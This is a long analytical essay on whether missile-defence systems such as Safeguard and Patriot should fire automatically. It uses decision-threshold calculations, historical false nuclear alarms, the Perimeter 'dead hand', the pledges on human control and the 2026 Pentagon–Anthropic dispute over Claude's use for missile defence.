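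A commander must choose the mode before the tracks appear, so p is a forecast about targets the system has not yet recommended. A saturation attack would raise p, since many of the new tracks would be real missiles. But a fault that produced ten false tracks at once would create the same pressure to switch to automatic mode when p was lowest.

### Stakes, base rate and risk tolerance

Hawley's remark about very high risk tolerance in a nuclear war combines the stakes (L and W), the base rate and risk tolerance itself, each of which can change separately.

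If the commander only wants to minimise expected loss, his risk tolerance depends only on the stakes and the interceptor's effectiveness. He should accept any chance of a wrong shot up to one minus the firing threshold. That limit is 99.996% in the city case and about 7% with an airliner at risk, so the same person would appear reckless in one war and very cautious in another.

A commander's temperament can also matter, and Lynn and colleagues allow for it by replacing each payoff with its subjective value to the person deciding. Suppose that a commander dreads large losses and weighs each loss by its square, so that twice as many deaths are four times as bad. With a friendly jet at risk, his firing threshold falls from 11% to about 1%, because a missile that gets through would cause the larger loss. With an airliner at risk, it rises from 93% to 99%, because shooting down the airliner would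 cause the larger loss. Safeguard's planners may therefore have accepted many wrong shots because they so feared the loss from a missed warhead, in which case "high risk tolerance" describes their attitude poorly.

When a war begins, the base rate of hostile tracks rises, so a commander needs less evidence to reach the firing threshold, but the threshold itself stays the same. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) similarly argue that scientists can't set standards of evidence from values alone, but also need information about base rates.

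Intelligence officers can estimate the base rate and engineers can test the interceptor, but commanders and governments have to decide how to weigh the losses. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, recommend that users be able to adjust a system's degree of autonomy as their risk tolerance or operational conditions change. They are right to list these separately, because a commander whose risk tolerance has not changed should still leave automatic mode if the enemy runs out of missiles while friendly aircraft keep flying.

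### Limits of the calculation

The formula ignores what happens to the next track, and a battery has only so many interceptors. If a shot also uses up an interceptor worth C, the threshold becomes

(W + C) / (W + e·L).

An interceptor's value depends on what it might stop later. In the city case, suppose the battery has a one-in-ten chance of running short and needing this interceptor for a real warhead. Then C is a tenth of 50,000, and the threshold rises 2,500-fold, from 0.00004 to about 0.1, because the stakes raise the value of the spare interceptor as much as the value of the present shot. When wrong shots do little harm in themselves, the threshold is roughly the chance that the battery will need the interceptor later. So even a system built for nuclear war cannot fire at everything that might be a warhead unless it has interceptors to spare. An attacker can exploit this by using decoys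 to empty the launchers.

The interceptor's effectiveness, e, may also be uncertain. The Army and outside scientists had a long public dispute over how well Patriot performed against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the technical arguments. If e is 0.1 instead of 0.8, the threshold for firing with a friendly jet at risk rises from 11% to 50%. A commander who overestimates e will fire too readily, even if he judges everything else correctly.

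Some losses are hard to express as numbers. *Who Goes There*, a study of how forces tell friend from foe, reports that missiles from American aircraft killed nine British soldiers in the Gulf War and caused considerable political controversy in Britain. Fear of such accidents had also limited the tactics that forces would use. A count of the deaths leaves out both effects. If damage to an alliance made the loss of a two-seat jet ten times as serious as the deaths of its crew, the threshold would rise from 11% to 56%. Ralston expects that commanders will always need some subjective judgement here.

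A commander may also refuse to trade some losses against others, for example by setting a fixed limit on the chance of shooting at a friendly aircraft, however many missiles get through. Ralston tried a version in which neither kind of misidentification could exceed 1%. His mediocre sensors could meet that limit, but the system then left a large fraction of aircraft unidentified, and somebody would still have to decide what the battery should do about them.

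A single probability can also hide how little the defenders know. A value of 50% may mean that strong evidence conflicts, or that there is hardly any evidence. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* argues that an automated system should convey ignorance and ambiguity to the operator, because evidence about identity is often sparse. The difference matters when deciding whether to wait, since a few more seconds are likely to help more when the battery has barely observed the track.

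The most dangerous simplification for an automatic mode is to assume that sensor errors are independent. Ralston multiplies the likelihood ratios of his sensors, which is correct only if one sensor's mistakes are unrelated to another's. On that assumption, adding three imperfect sources would reduce the share of friendly aircraft mislabelled as hostile from about 1% to 0.2%, while the system still identified half the enemy aircraft. But he notes that a data network may repeat an earlier reading from a similar sensor, and he leaves partial correlation for later research.

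Suppose that one track in 1,000 is hostile, and that two sources each indicate "hostile" with a likelihood ratio of 30. The track has a 47% chance of being hostile if the sources are independent, and a 3% chance if one merely repeats the other. With a friendly jet at risk, the battery should fire in the first case and hold fire in the second, although the operator's screen might look the same in both.

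Errors can also be correlated from one track to the next. A classifier that mislabels 0.1% of innocent tracks may be wrong every time about one unusual type of flight and right about nearly everything else. If several batteries run the same software, they may all make the same mistake. A human crew can share a mistaken belief too, but an operator who has to approve each shot can stop after the first mistake. In automatic mode, the system will keep firing at that type of flight until somebody notices the pattern and changes the setting.

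## Does nuclear war itself justify automatic firing?

Hawley accepts Safeguard's automation because a commander in an all-out nuclear war can put up with many wrong shots. That tolerance makes sense only if the attack is real. In the city example, the battery should fire at an object with one chance in 25,000 of being a warhead, because a wrong shot would kill only two people. That threshold may be about right once a nuclear exchange has begun. On an ordinary day, the same shot could frighten another nuclear-armed state into starting a war, so the threshold would be far higher.

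The case for automatic firing in a nuclear war therefore depends on how reliably the defenders can tell that one has begun. Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet warning systems gave several false alarms of an attack.

### Three false alarms

American early warning relied on satellites, which detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and radars, which then tracked the missile itself. Safeguard's long-range radar had joined this network after the rest of the site closed. Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, but that other things in the atmosphere and on the ground produce similar heat signals. From the start of 1979 to the end of June 1980, the command posts held 147 conferences about detections that might have been threats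 to North America, roughly one every four days. In that time, officers called four conferences at the next level, which brings in people as senior as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They had never called the final type, which brings in the president.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a mass Soviet attack. Somebody had let simulated data into the live computer system by mistake. Press reports at the time said the alarm lasted about six minutes. Officers ended it by checking data from the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing.

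The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at about 2:26 a.m., when a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later a display at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched missiles.

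Within minutes, every command post had decided that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were receiving reports of different attacks. The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own staff could not see what they were sending. Three days later, they ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault recurred, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

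On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported one American missile, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a malfunction. He said in a 2013 BBC interview that 23 minutes passed before he could be sure nothing had happened. According to later accounts, sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused the false alarm. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, attributes Petrov's decision to a guess and gut instinct, backed by his understanding that a real American attack would involve a massive salvo.

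The American officers could check the processed warning against data from the sensors that were supposed to have produced it. Petrov had much less to check, so he relied on his idea of how a war would start. That reasoning worked in 1983, but it would have failed against a small attack or an accidental launch. Safeguard had an operating mode for accidental launches, and a defence built to stop a few stray missiles must be ready to fire when a warning shows only a few missiles, which Petrov took for a fault.

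None of these three alarms would by itself have made Safeguard fire, because there was no missile in any of the cases and Safeguard could attack only objects that its own radars were tracking. The danger was that a false warning could have persuaded a president to release the weapons, leaving the computer to respond to any real objects its radars detected.

Two of the four higher-level conferences involved real objects. In October 1979, a radar in Oregon picked up a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported a missile launch with a predicted impact. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and data from one suggested an unusual range of possible targets. An automatic defence that somebody had already released might have fired at the rocket body or at the missiles.

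Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked in June 1980 because people corrected the machine's mistake. But they also asked whether the same controllers, who seemed confused even after recognising the error, could have handled a real attack just after a false alarm. An automatic mode would be useful in that situation because it would keep working while people argued about the displays.

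### What a mistaken interception could cost

Spartan's nuclear warhead had a yield of about five megatons, and Sprint's a few kilotons. Soviet missiles would have come from the north, so many Spartan bursts would have been above Canada. In the 1962 Starfish Prime test, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The electromagnetic pulse put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, and the radiation damaged several satellites. Sprint's smaller warhead would have exploded much lower, in the air over North Dakota.

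Either burst could also black out part of the radar's view. After a mistaken shot, a blackout would deprive the defenders of evidence they needed to find out that there was no attack. Officers who lost part of their radar picture seconds after a nuclear explosion might reasonably conclude that the enemy had caused both.

An interceptor can do harm without hitting anything, because the other side may mistake it for an attack. It produces a hot rocket plume as it rises from its silo, and for the first minute or so a foreign satellite crew may be unable to tell it from an offensive missile. If it carries a nuclear warhead, the crew may then detect an explosion.

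A mistaken shot could also destroy a peaceful rocket, possibly with people on board. In January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from Norway to study the aurora, and Russian radar crews took it for a possible submarine missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the crews. President Yeltsin's aides reportedly activated the case he would have used to authorise a nuclear response. Analysts disagree about how dangerous the incident was. A defence that calculated impact points would not have fired at the rocket, which was going to land near Svalbard, but no defence can calculate a reliable impact point while a rocket's motor is still burning.

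The firing threshold shows how much the risk of provoking a war matters. The table uses the numbers from the city example and adds a chance that a wrong shot starts a nuclear war that kills 100 million people. All the figures are invented.

| Chance that a wrong shot starts a war | Expected deaths from a wrong shot | Firing threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.004% |
| 1 in a million | 102 | 0.2% |
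| 1 in 10,000 | 10,002 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,002 | 67% |

If a wrong shot has one chance in a thousand of starting a war, the battery defending a city should hold fire unless the object is more likely than not to be a warhead. During a nuclear exchange, that risk largely disappears because the war has already started, so the commander can accept wrong shots. They are most dangerous during a false alarm, when he may believe that he is at war.

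Not firing carries a similar risk, which this calculation leaves out. If an accidentally launched missile destroyed a city, the victim's government might retaliate. If the chance of a war on the same scale were one in ten, the expected loss from letting the warhead through would be about 10 million lives, and even in the bottom row of the table the threshold would fall from 67% to about 2%. The ability to stop a single stray warhead also gives a country's leaders a reason to wait before escalating, which is a better argument for fast interception than the size of the city.

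### Why interception is safer than retaliation

A defender of automatic firing can reply that a mistaken interception is less harmful than a mistaken retaliation, which could destroy a country. This is plainly true if the interceptor has no nuclear warhead. Modern American interceptors destroy a warhead by colliding with it. A mistaken shot would usually scatter debris and waste an interceptor, leaving fewer for a real attack, though it could also destroy a space launch or alarm another country. An automatic mode for such weapons seems defensible in the nearly empty space above the atmosphere, once there is good evidence of an attack.

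The reply is weaker for nuclear interceptors. One Spartan burst would have been much less destructive than a salvo of Minuteman missiles, but another government would still have had to interpret a nuclear explosion. Safeguard's designers seem to have recognised this, since they required the president's authorisation before the computer could launch anything.

The case for automatic interception does not apply to retaliation, because a retaliatory missile does not stop the warheads already in flight. In the threshold formula, *e* is the share of the threatened loss that a shot prevents. For retaliation, *e* is close to zero, which raises the threshold towards certainty. A government might still save some lives by destroying enemy missiles before they are launched, and it might fear losing its own missiles if it waited.

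According to *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023), that second fear led the United States to adopt a "launch-under-attack" posture in 1979, which gives the president the option of launching before the enemy's warheads arrive. Planners had about 30 minutes and needed five for the launch sequence, which left 25 to detect and assess the attack, reach the president and make the decision. The paper cites simulations in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles survive a first strike in their silos. American missile submarines at sea would be even harder to destroy. If enough weapons survive, the president loses little by waiting for proof, and an enemy has almost as much reason to fear retaliation that comes an hour later.

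Falcone and colleagues prefer "decide under attack", a posture that the retired admiral James Winnefeld proposed. The president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false. If he died or lost contact with his forces, they would carry out the strike. This gives people far longer to discover a mistake, but it makes firing the default, as in an automatic mode. Falcone and colleagues recognise that an enemy might fake an attack convincingly across several systems, wait for the order and then cut communications. They expect the delay and alternative communication channels to protect against this, since those channels should still work if there has been no real attack.

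### Perimeter and the American "dead hand"

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand" in the West, to retaliate after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Its best-documented part is a set of command rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. The Soviet military tested the system in 1984 and put it into service in 1985.

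Much of what outsiders know about the rest of the system comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, and from the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed him and others for *The Dead Hand* (2009). In their account, the leadership had to switch the system on during a crisis. It then checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for loss of contact with the General Staff. If it found both, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker, who could launch the command rockets. Hoffman reports that the designers considered a fully automatic version, without those officers, but that the leadership did not adopt it.

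In other descriptions, including many in the Russian press, the machine makes the final decision. Outsiders also do not know whether the system runs all the time or how Russia has changed it since. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it still existed and was on duty.

If Yarynich was right, Perimeter's design was more cautious than its nickname suggests. It required explosions, which are much harder to mistake than a heat signal or a number on a screen. Leaders who trusted it also had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because they knew somebody would retaliate if they died. But a single nuclear accident combined with a communications failure could have met some of its conditions, and then preventing a launch would have depended on the officers in the bunker.

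In 2019, the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that America needed its own "dead hand". They worried that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would leave a president too little time to respond. Among several options, they proposed an artificial intelligence system that would detect an attack, choose from responses that leaders had decided in advance, and direct the nuclear forces. This went further than Perimeter as Yarynich described it, because the system would have to act on warning of an attack as well as on its effects.

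Luke O'Brien replied on the same site that the idea should remain "a dead issue". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's centre for artificial intelligence, strongly favoured the military's use of AI but said that nuclear command and control was the one area where he paused. The proposal would also speed up retaliation because time is short, but a country with submarines at sea can retaliate later instead.

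Engineers also cannot train a warning system on many real nuclear attacks, so they have to use simulations based on intelligence about foreign missiles. Falcone and colleagues warn that a system trained mainly on Russian and Chinese missiles might misread a new North Korean one. They add that years of correct "no attack" reports would lead people to trust the system more than its performance in an attack justified. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, an August 2026 commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters supported using AI to study how conflicts escalate, but judged that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

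### What governments have promised

The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France have all said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (last reviewed July 2026). In November 2024, China joined the United States in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China said in a 2025 white paper that all relevant weapons systems should be under human control. In May 2026, the Trump administration said it would in all cases keep a human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

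President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and discussed the wider military use of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI. Bessent also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", a phrase that might not cover a single air defence shot. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. China's official news agency gave a vaguer version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

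In December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt a resolution titled *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* into nuclear command systems. The resolution demands human control and oversight of those systems and urges nuclear-armed states to declare that the systems will not autonomously initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

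These votes do not show that the nuclear powers want machines to launch their missiles. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school, reports that the three Western powers objected because the text left out the possible benefits of AI. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reported that India, despite abstaining, told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution is not binding, and the Arms Control Association says the major nuclear powers have no agreed definitions and are not holding talks on how to apply the principle.

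The promises would also leave the status of a system like Safeguard unclear. A president had to authorise nuclear use before Safeguard could fire, so a government could say that a human had made the decision. But the computer chose each target and launched each nuclear interceptor, which would not count as "in the loop" under the 2012 Pentagon definition that the Arms Control Association uses. The question still has some practical importance because analysts generally believe that the interceptors around Moscow carry nuclear warheads. The promises do not cover interceptors without nuclear warheads.

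### The Star Wars dispute

The United States argued publicly and at length about automatic missile defence in the 1980s. In March 1983, President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". One aim was to destroy Soviet missiles in the boost phase, the three to five minutes when their motors were burning. A missile is then bright and slow, and has not yet released its warheads and decoys, so one hit can destroy ten warheads.

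Safeguard could wait for the president because its targets took about half an hour to arrive, but a boost-phase defence would have to fire almost as soon as a satellite detected a launch. At a Senate hearing in April 1984, administration officials acknowledged that a computer might have to make the decision to fire. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the decision-making process, and Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, replied that he had not. Senator Joseph Biden pressed the witnesses on whether a mistaken shot could provoke the Soviet Union into launching its missiles.

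The senators had found a real difference from Safeguard. A boost-phase weapon would depend heavily on heat sensors, and reflected sunlight had fooled sensors of that kind in Petrov's case seven months earlier. There would be no time to confirm the launch by radar or calculate where the missile was going, so a rocket carrying a satellite or a crew might look much like an attack. The shot would also take place over or near the other country's territory. Officials could have programmed exceptions for announced space launches, but an attacker could then have disguised a missile as one of those launches.

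David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for the US Navy, objected on other grounds. He resigned from the programme's advisory panel on computing in June 1985 and published his reasons that year in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. He argued that the programmers could not specify what the software should do because they could not know exactly what the targets and decoys would look like. They also could not test it in a realistic nuclear attack. Large programs become dependable only after users find errors and programmers correct them, but this one would have to work the first time, with no chance of repairs during a battle that lasted minutes. Parnas did not think better programming methods, mathematical proofs of correctness or artificial intelligence would remove the problem.

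The Eastport Study Group, which the programme had asked for advice, replied that engineers could make the software manageable by designing the battle stations to be only loosely coordinated. Each station would then need simpler programs that engineers could test separately, and one failure would not bring down the rest. Parnas answered that the stations would still need one another's data to track warheads and tell them from decoys. Frederick Brooks, another leading software engineer, saw no reason why engineers could not build the software with existing methods. In 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment took a view closer to Parnas's, judging that there was a significant probability of catastrophic failure the first time the system was used in a real war.

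Safeguard partly supports both sides. Its engineers delivered large, fast software that guided interceptors successfully, but they never tested it against a full-scale attack, which was Parnas's main worry. His objection weakens the claim that a shield would work more than the claim that it should fire automatically. If an interceptor had one chance in a hundred of success instead of one in two, the threshold in the original city example would rise only from 0.004% to 0.2%, so a poor defence would still be worth firing in a real attack. Software that nobody can test realistically is a bigger problem in peacetime, because nobody would know how often it would fire at the wrong thing.

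### A missile hypothetical in 2026

The nuclear example came up again in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's terms prohibited the military from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. In *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, Albergotti (2026) reported for the news site Semafor that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had posed a hypothetical question to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Michael asked whether the company would refuse to help because of its ban if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them.

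Reports broadly agree on the exchange but differ on the details. Albergotti placed it in early December 2025. A Washington Post report, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026), placed it in January 2026 and described a single intercontinental missile in what a defence official called a nuclear scenario. The official said Amodei in effect told the Pentagon to call the company and work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract would have let the military use Claude for missile defence.

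Michael later gave his own version on a podcast, which SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reported. He described a scenario with 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile and said that the planned Golden Dome missile defence would need AI. He argued that a human operator might not be able to pick out the target by eye, but that an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would take place in space and target only an incoming weapon. He said Anthropic offered exceptions for this case and for drone swarms. He rejected that approach because he could not predict every use the military might have for AI over the next 20 years.

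The two sides therefore seem to have agreed on allowing automatic firing at the missile, but they disagreed about whether that should lead to allowing it in general. Michael's argument relies on the shortage of time and the absence of innocent objects in space, and neither helps the Pentagon decide what a drone or an underwater vehicle should be allowed to attack. Michael also assumes that the missile is real. Amodei's broader objection was that frontier AI systems are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons," as he wrote in a statement quoted in Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). If he is right, that is a problem for missile defence too, although the consequences of letting a warhead through could justify using an unreliable system only there.

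Michael reasonably complained that a military that must negotiate a new exception for each threat may not have one when it needs it. He also said that the Pentagon was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy according to risk. Separately, he gave the example of a laser that shoots down drones over a base where soldiers are sleeping. Automatic fire may well be justified there, but that depends on what else flies near the base and how well the laser's sensors can recognise it.

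## How the automatic mode moved to Patriot

Patriot's automatic mode was so unlike anything in the Army's earlier air defences that Hawley asked a systems engineer at the prime contractor where its engagement-control algorithms had come from, and so learned of the link to Safeguard.

### One engineer's remark

Hawley is the only source for the link, and he does not name the engineer, date the conversation or cite a document. *The Patriot Air Defense System*, an appendix to an Army history of the 1991 Gulf War, traces the system to research that began in 1965 and a 1967 contract with Raytheon for a missile then called SAM-D. Its account of the development years does not mention Safeguard.

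The claim is still plausible. Raytheon had built Safeguard's missile-site radar, and Martin Marietta, which made the Sprint interceptor, later made Patriot's missiles as Raytheon's subcontractor. In both systems, a computer steered the radar electronically. SAM-D made little progress until the mid-1970s, and by then Safeguard's software was finished.

But Patriot had a closer predecessor in ordinary air defence. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes the AN/TSQ-73 Missile Minder, an earlier command system that recommended which unit should engage which threat. It could also generate the commands for an air battle automatically if its operators allowed it. Patriot moved this kind of decision-making logic into the weapon itself, so some of its automation may have come from the Missile Minder.

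It is also unclear from the engineer's remark how much Raytheon borrowed. Safeguard identified threats largely by calculating where they would land, which doesn't work for aircraft because they can turn. The easiest parts to reuse would have been those that ranked threats, assigned interceptors and launched them without waiting for approval.

Hawley's criticism does not depend on whether the engineer is right, because a mode can be unsuitable for a mission whatever its origin. The origin matters more for judging the designers, and Hawley gives two explanations for it. One is that the Army included the mode because it was available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War situations, which sounds like convenience. The other is that the need to survive saturation attacks led to the mode's development, which is a good engineering reason.

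### Patriot's two modes in practice

An officer and an enlisted operator control a Patriot battery from two consoles in one van. According to the U.S. Army field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), they mainly monitor the system in automatic mode, though they can override it and engage targets manually.

Identification has a separate setting, which can also be manual or automatic. The manual implies that crews can set the two independently, which would allow four combinations.

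| | Manual identification | Automatic identification |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic engagement | People decide what is hostile and when to fire | The computer labels tracks and people decide when to fire |
| Automatic engagement | People label tracks and the computer fires at the hostile ones | The computer does both and people can intervene |

A crew that combined automatic engagement with manual identification would still identify tracks itself, which is the judgement that depends most on outside information. But it would have to do this for every track, which is difficult in a large attack.

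When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units in its tactical guidance not to use automatic mode. This was consistent with Hawley's early studies, although some people in the Army had wanted automatic to be the preferred mode. By 1987, the Army told operators in the manual to select the mode according to their unit's standing procedures.

This safeguard was much weaker than the presidential release and locked missile cells of the system the mode supposedly came from. A Patriot crew had the mode control at its consoles, and a commander could lift the restriction by changing the unit's instructions.

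### The two systems compared

When Patriot entered service, it could engage only aircraft, including helicopters. Later upgrades let it engage short-range ballistic missiles as well, which changed only some of the conditions that affect automatic firing.

| Condition | Safeguard | Patriot against aircraft | Patriot against ballistic missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude and clutter | Mostly above the atmosphere, with Sprint firing inside it | Very low to very high altitude, with clutter near the ground | The missile's final descent into the same airspace |
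| Objects in view | Warheads, debris, satellites, meteors | Aircraft of both sides, and missiles they have fired | Warheads and missile debris, as well as aircraft |
| Friendly and civil traffic | Outgoing Minuteman missiles on predictable paths | Allied aircraft, and airliners where they still fly | The same |
| Time to decide | Roughly two minutes for Spartan and ten seconds for Sprint | Often minutes, but less for low or fast targets | Seconds |
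| Cost of a miss | A nuclear explosion, probably on a missile field | Usually conventional bombs on a base or unit | Usually a conventional warhead, possibly a chemical one |
| Cost of a wrong shot | A nuclear burst, which could be disastrous outside a war | A friendly crew or an airliner's passengers | The same, or an interceptor wasted on debris |
| Release | President, coded messages and a switch in each cell | Rules of engagement, unit procedures and the crew's mode setting | The same |

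Against aircraft, Patriot lacked nearly everything that made Safeguard's automation reasonable. The Cold War situations Hawley mentions could have been exceptions. In a mass air attack on Europe, the operators might have had too many targets to check, and some of the aircraft might have carried nuclear weapons. SAM-D was to carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. But even then, allied aircraft would have been flying nearby.

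Ballistic missiles brought back only two of Safeguard's conditions, a predictable path and very little time.

### Why the logic was brittle

Hawley explains brittleness by saying that algorithms sort the world into black and white and handle grey cases badly. Few cases above the atmosphere are grey, but an aircraft's motion reveals much less about whether it is hostile than a warhead's path does. Friendly and enemy aircraft can fly at the same speed and height, and both can turn, dive or return by an unexpected route.

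A Patriot battery could label a track as a friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown or hostile, which allowed for some doubt about whose aircraft it was. But to act, the system had to turn these degrees of confidence into a decision to fire or not.

A friendly aircraft in an unusual situation can also fail several tests at once. Suppose that 1,000 friendly aircraft fly past a battery each day, that 1% have a dead transponder, and that 1% are outside their assigned corridor. If the two problems were unrelated, one aircraft would have both about every ten days. But one hit from enemy fire can disable the transponder and force the pilot to take a shorter way home. If half the aircraft with dead transponders were also off course, five aircraft a day would have both problems. In this example, a designer who tested each problem separately would underestimate by a factor of 50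 how often a friendly aircraft would fail both tests and look like an enemy.

Operators can resolve some of these cases only if they know why the computer reached its answer. In *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (1994), Hawley wrote that much of Patriot's rule-based logic was hard-coded in software and not apparent to its operators. An operator who sees the label "hostile" may therefore not be able to tell whether several strong pieces of evidence support it or the track only just met a rule.

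### What "all-or-none" means

Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode is that it was mostly "all-or-none", with few "decision leverage points". A leverage point is a place in the engagement where an operator can change what the system does next without taking over the whole job. The operator might hold one doubtful track while the computer continues with the rest, or require stronger evidence before it fires in one part of the sky.

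Hawley and colleagues explain the difference with two terms from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. People and computers share control when they handle different parts of a task at the same time, and trade control when one takes over from the other. Hawley and colleagues argue that a Patriot operator who switches to automatic mode for a ballistic missile is trading control.

Operators still had some control. They could override the computer or abort a missile in flight, and the identification setting let them keep part of the work. Hawley also writes that batteries in 2003 were in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests that crews could by then use automatic fire against missiles alone. This restriction would be useful because it would leave decisions about aircraft to people, but it would not protect an aircraft that the computer mistook for a missile.

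Hawley's phrase is a little too strong for the controls, but it describes the operator's position well. The operator could stop an engagement once he knew it was wrong, but he had few ways to make the system more conservative while he was still unsure.

### Ballistic missiles and the case for automatic fire

The Army upgraded Patriot in two stages. The first, PAC-1, was mainly a software change. In a 1986 test, a Patriot with special software intercepted an Army Lance missile, showing that it could knock a short-range missile off course, though it was unlikely to destroy the warhead. Units began using the PAC-1 software in 1988. The second stage, PAC-2, included a better fuse and warhead. Only three PAC-2 missiles existed when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and all were being used for testing. The Army sent them to Saudi Arabia with "experimental" still stencilled on their sides.

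Iraq's modified Scuds came down at about six times the speed of sound, or roughly 2 kilometres a second. If an operator took ten seconds to approve a shot, the missile would travel about 20 kilometres in that time. *The Patriot Air Defense System* says one battery defended an area 6 to 12 miles (about 10 to 19 kilometres) across. The computer normally fired less than a minute before impact, and in that time the crew also had to notice the target, understand it and leave the interceptor time to fly.

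The Scuds also tended to break into three pieces as they fell, so five of them could look like fifteen objects on the radar. One operator spending ten seconds on each object would have needed two and a half minutes to check all fifteen. Hawley himself accepts a high level of automation for this kind of attack.

Army researchers had studied this problem before with crews of the AN/TSQ-73. *Analysis of Manual Threat Evaluation and Weapons Assignment* describes a six-day experiment in which they varied the attacking aircraft, the number of available fire units and the crew arrangement. The computer recorded when operators used their switches. The researchers wanted to find the point at which an overloaded crew should change from manual to automatic operation. Under this principle, crews would switch to automatic mode when they could no longer cope, then switch back.

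The time limit was a good reason to let the computer fire, but the battery still needed some way to tell the warheads from the debris. A full battery had 32 missiles ready to fire. Firing two at each of fifteen objects would have used 30 of them to stop five warheads. The missiles cost about a million dollars each, and the crew would have needed time to reload.

### How many Scuds Patriot stopped

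The Gulf War seemed to prove that automatic fire worked. President Bush told Raytheon's workers in February 1991 that Patriot had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition's forces, predicted that historians would single Patriot out as the key to the campaign. Hawley and colleagues later said its success had dramatically demonstrated the value of automating engagements.

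The Army soon had to lower its claims. By April 1992, it estimated that Patriot had succeeded in about 70% of its engagements in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel. Later that year, Congress's General Accounting Office concluded that only about 9% of the engagements had the strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead. The Army had collected too little evidence to tell whether many of the others had succeeded.

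Theodore Postol and George Lewis, physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued from television recordings that Patriot had destroyed very few warheads, perhaps none. The Army's defenders replied that ordinary cameras were too slow. This is a reasonable objection to using the recordings to determine exactly when a Patriot exploded, because a Patriot and a Scud closed on each other at nearly ten times the speed of sound, or about 100 metres between video frames. But some recordings show a Scud hitting the ground and exploding, which the objection does not explain. Hawley cites Postol's work but declines to judge how well Patriot performed.

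People disagreed partly because they counted different things as a success. A Patriot that hit an incoming missile's empty fuel tank had made an interception, but the warhead could still explode. Knocking the warhead off course might have saved an airfield in the desert, but over Tel Aviv the warhead could still have landed on another street.

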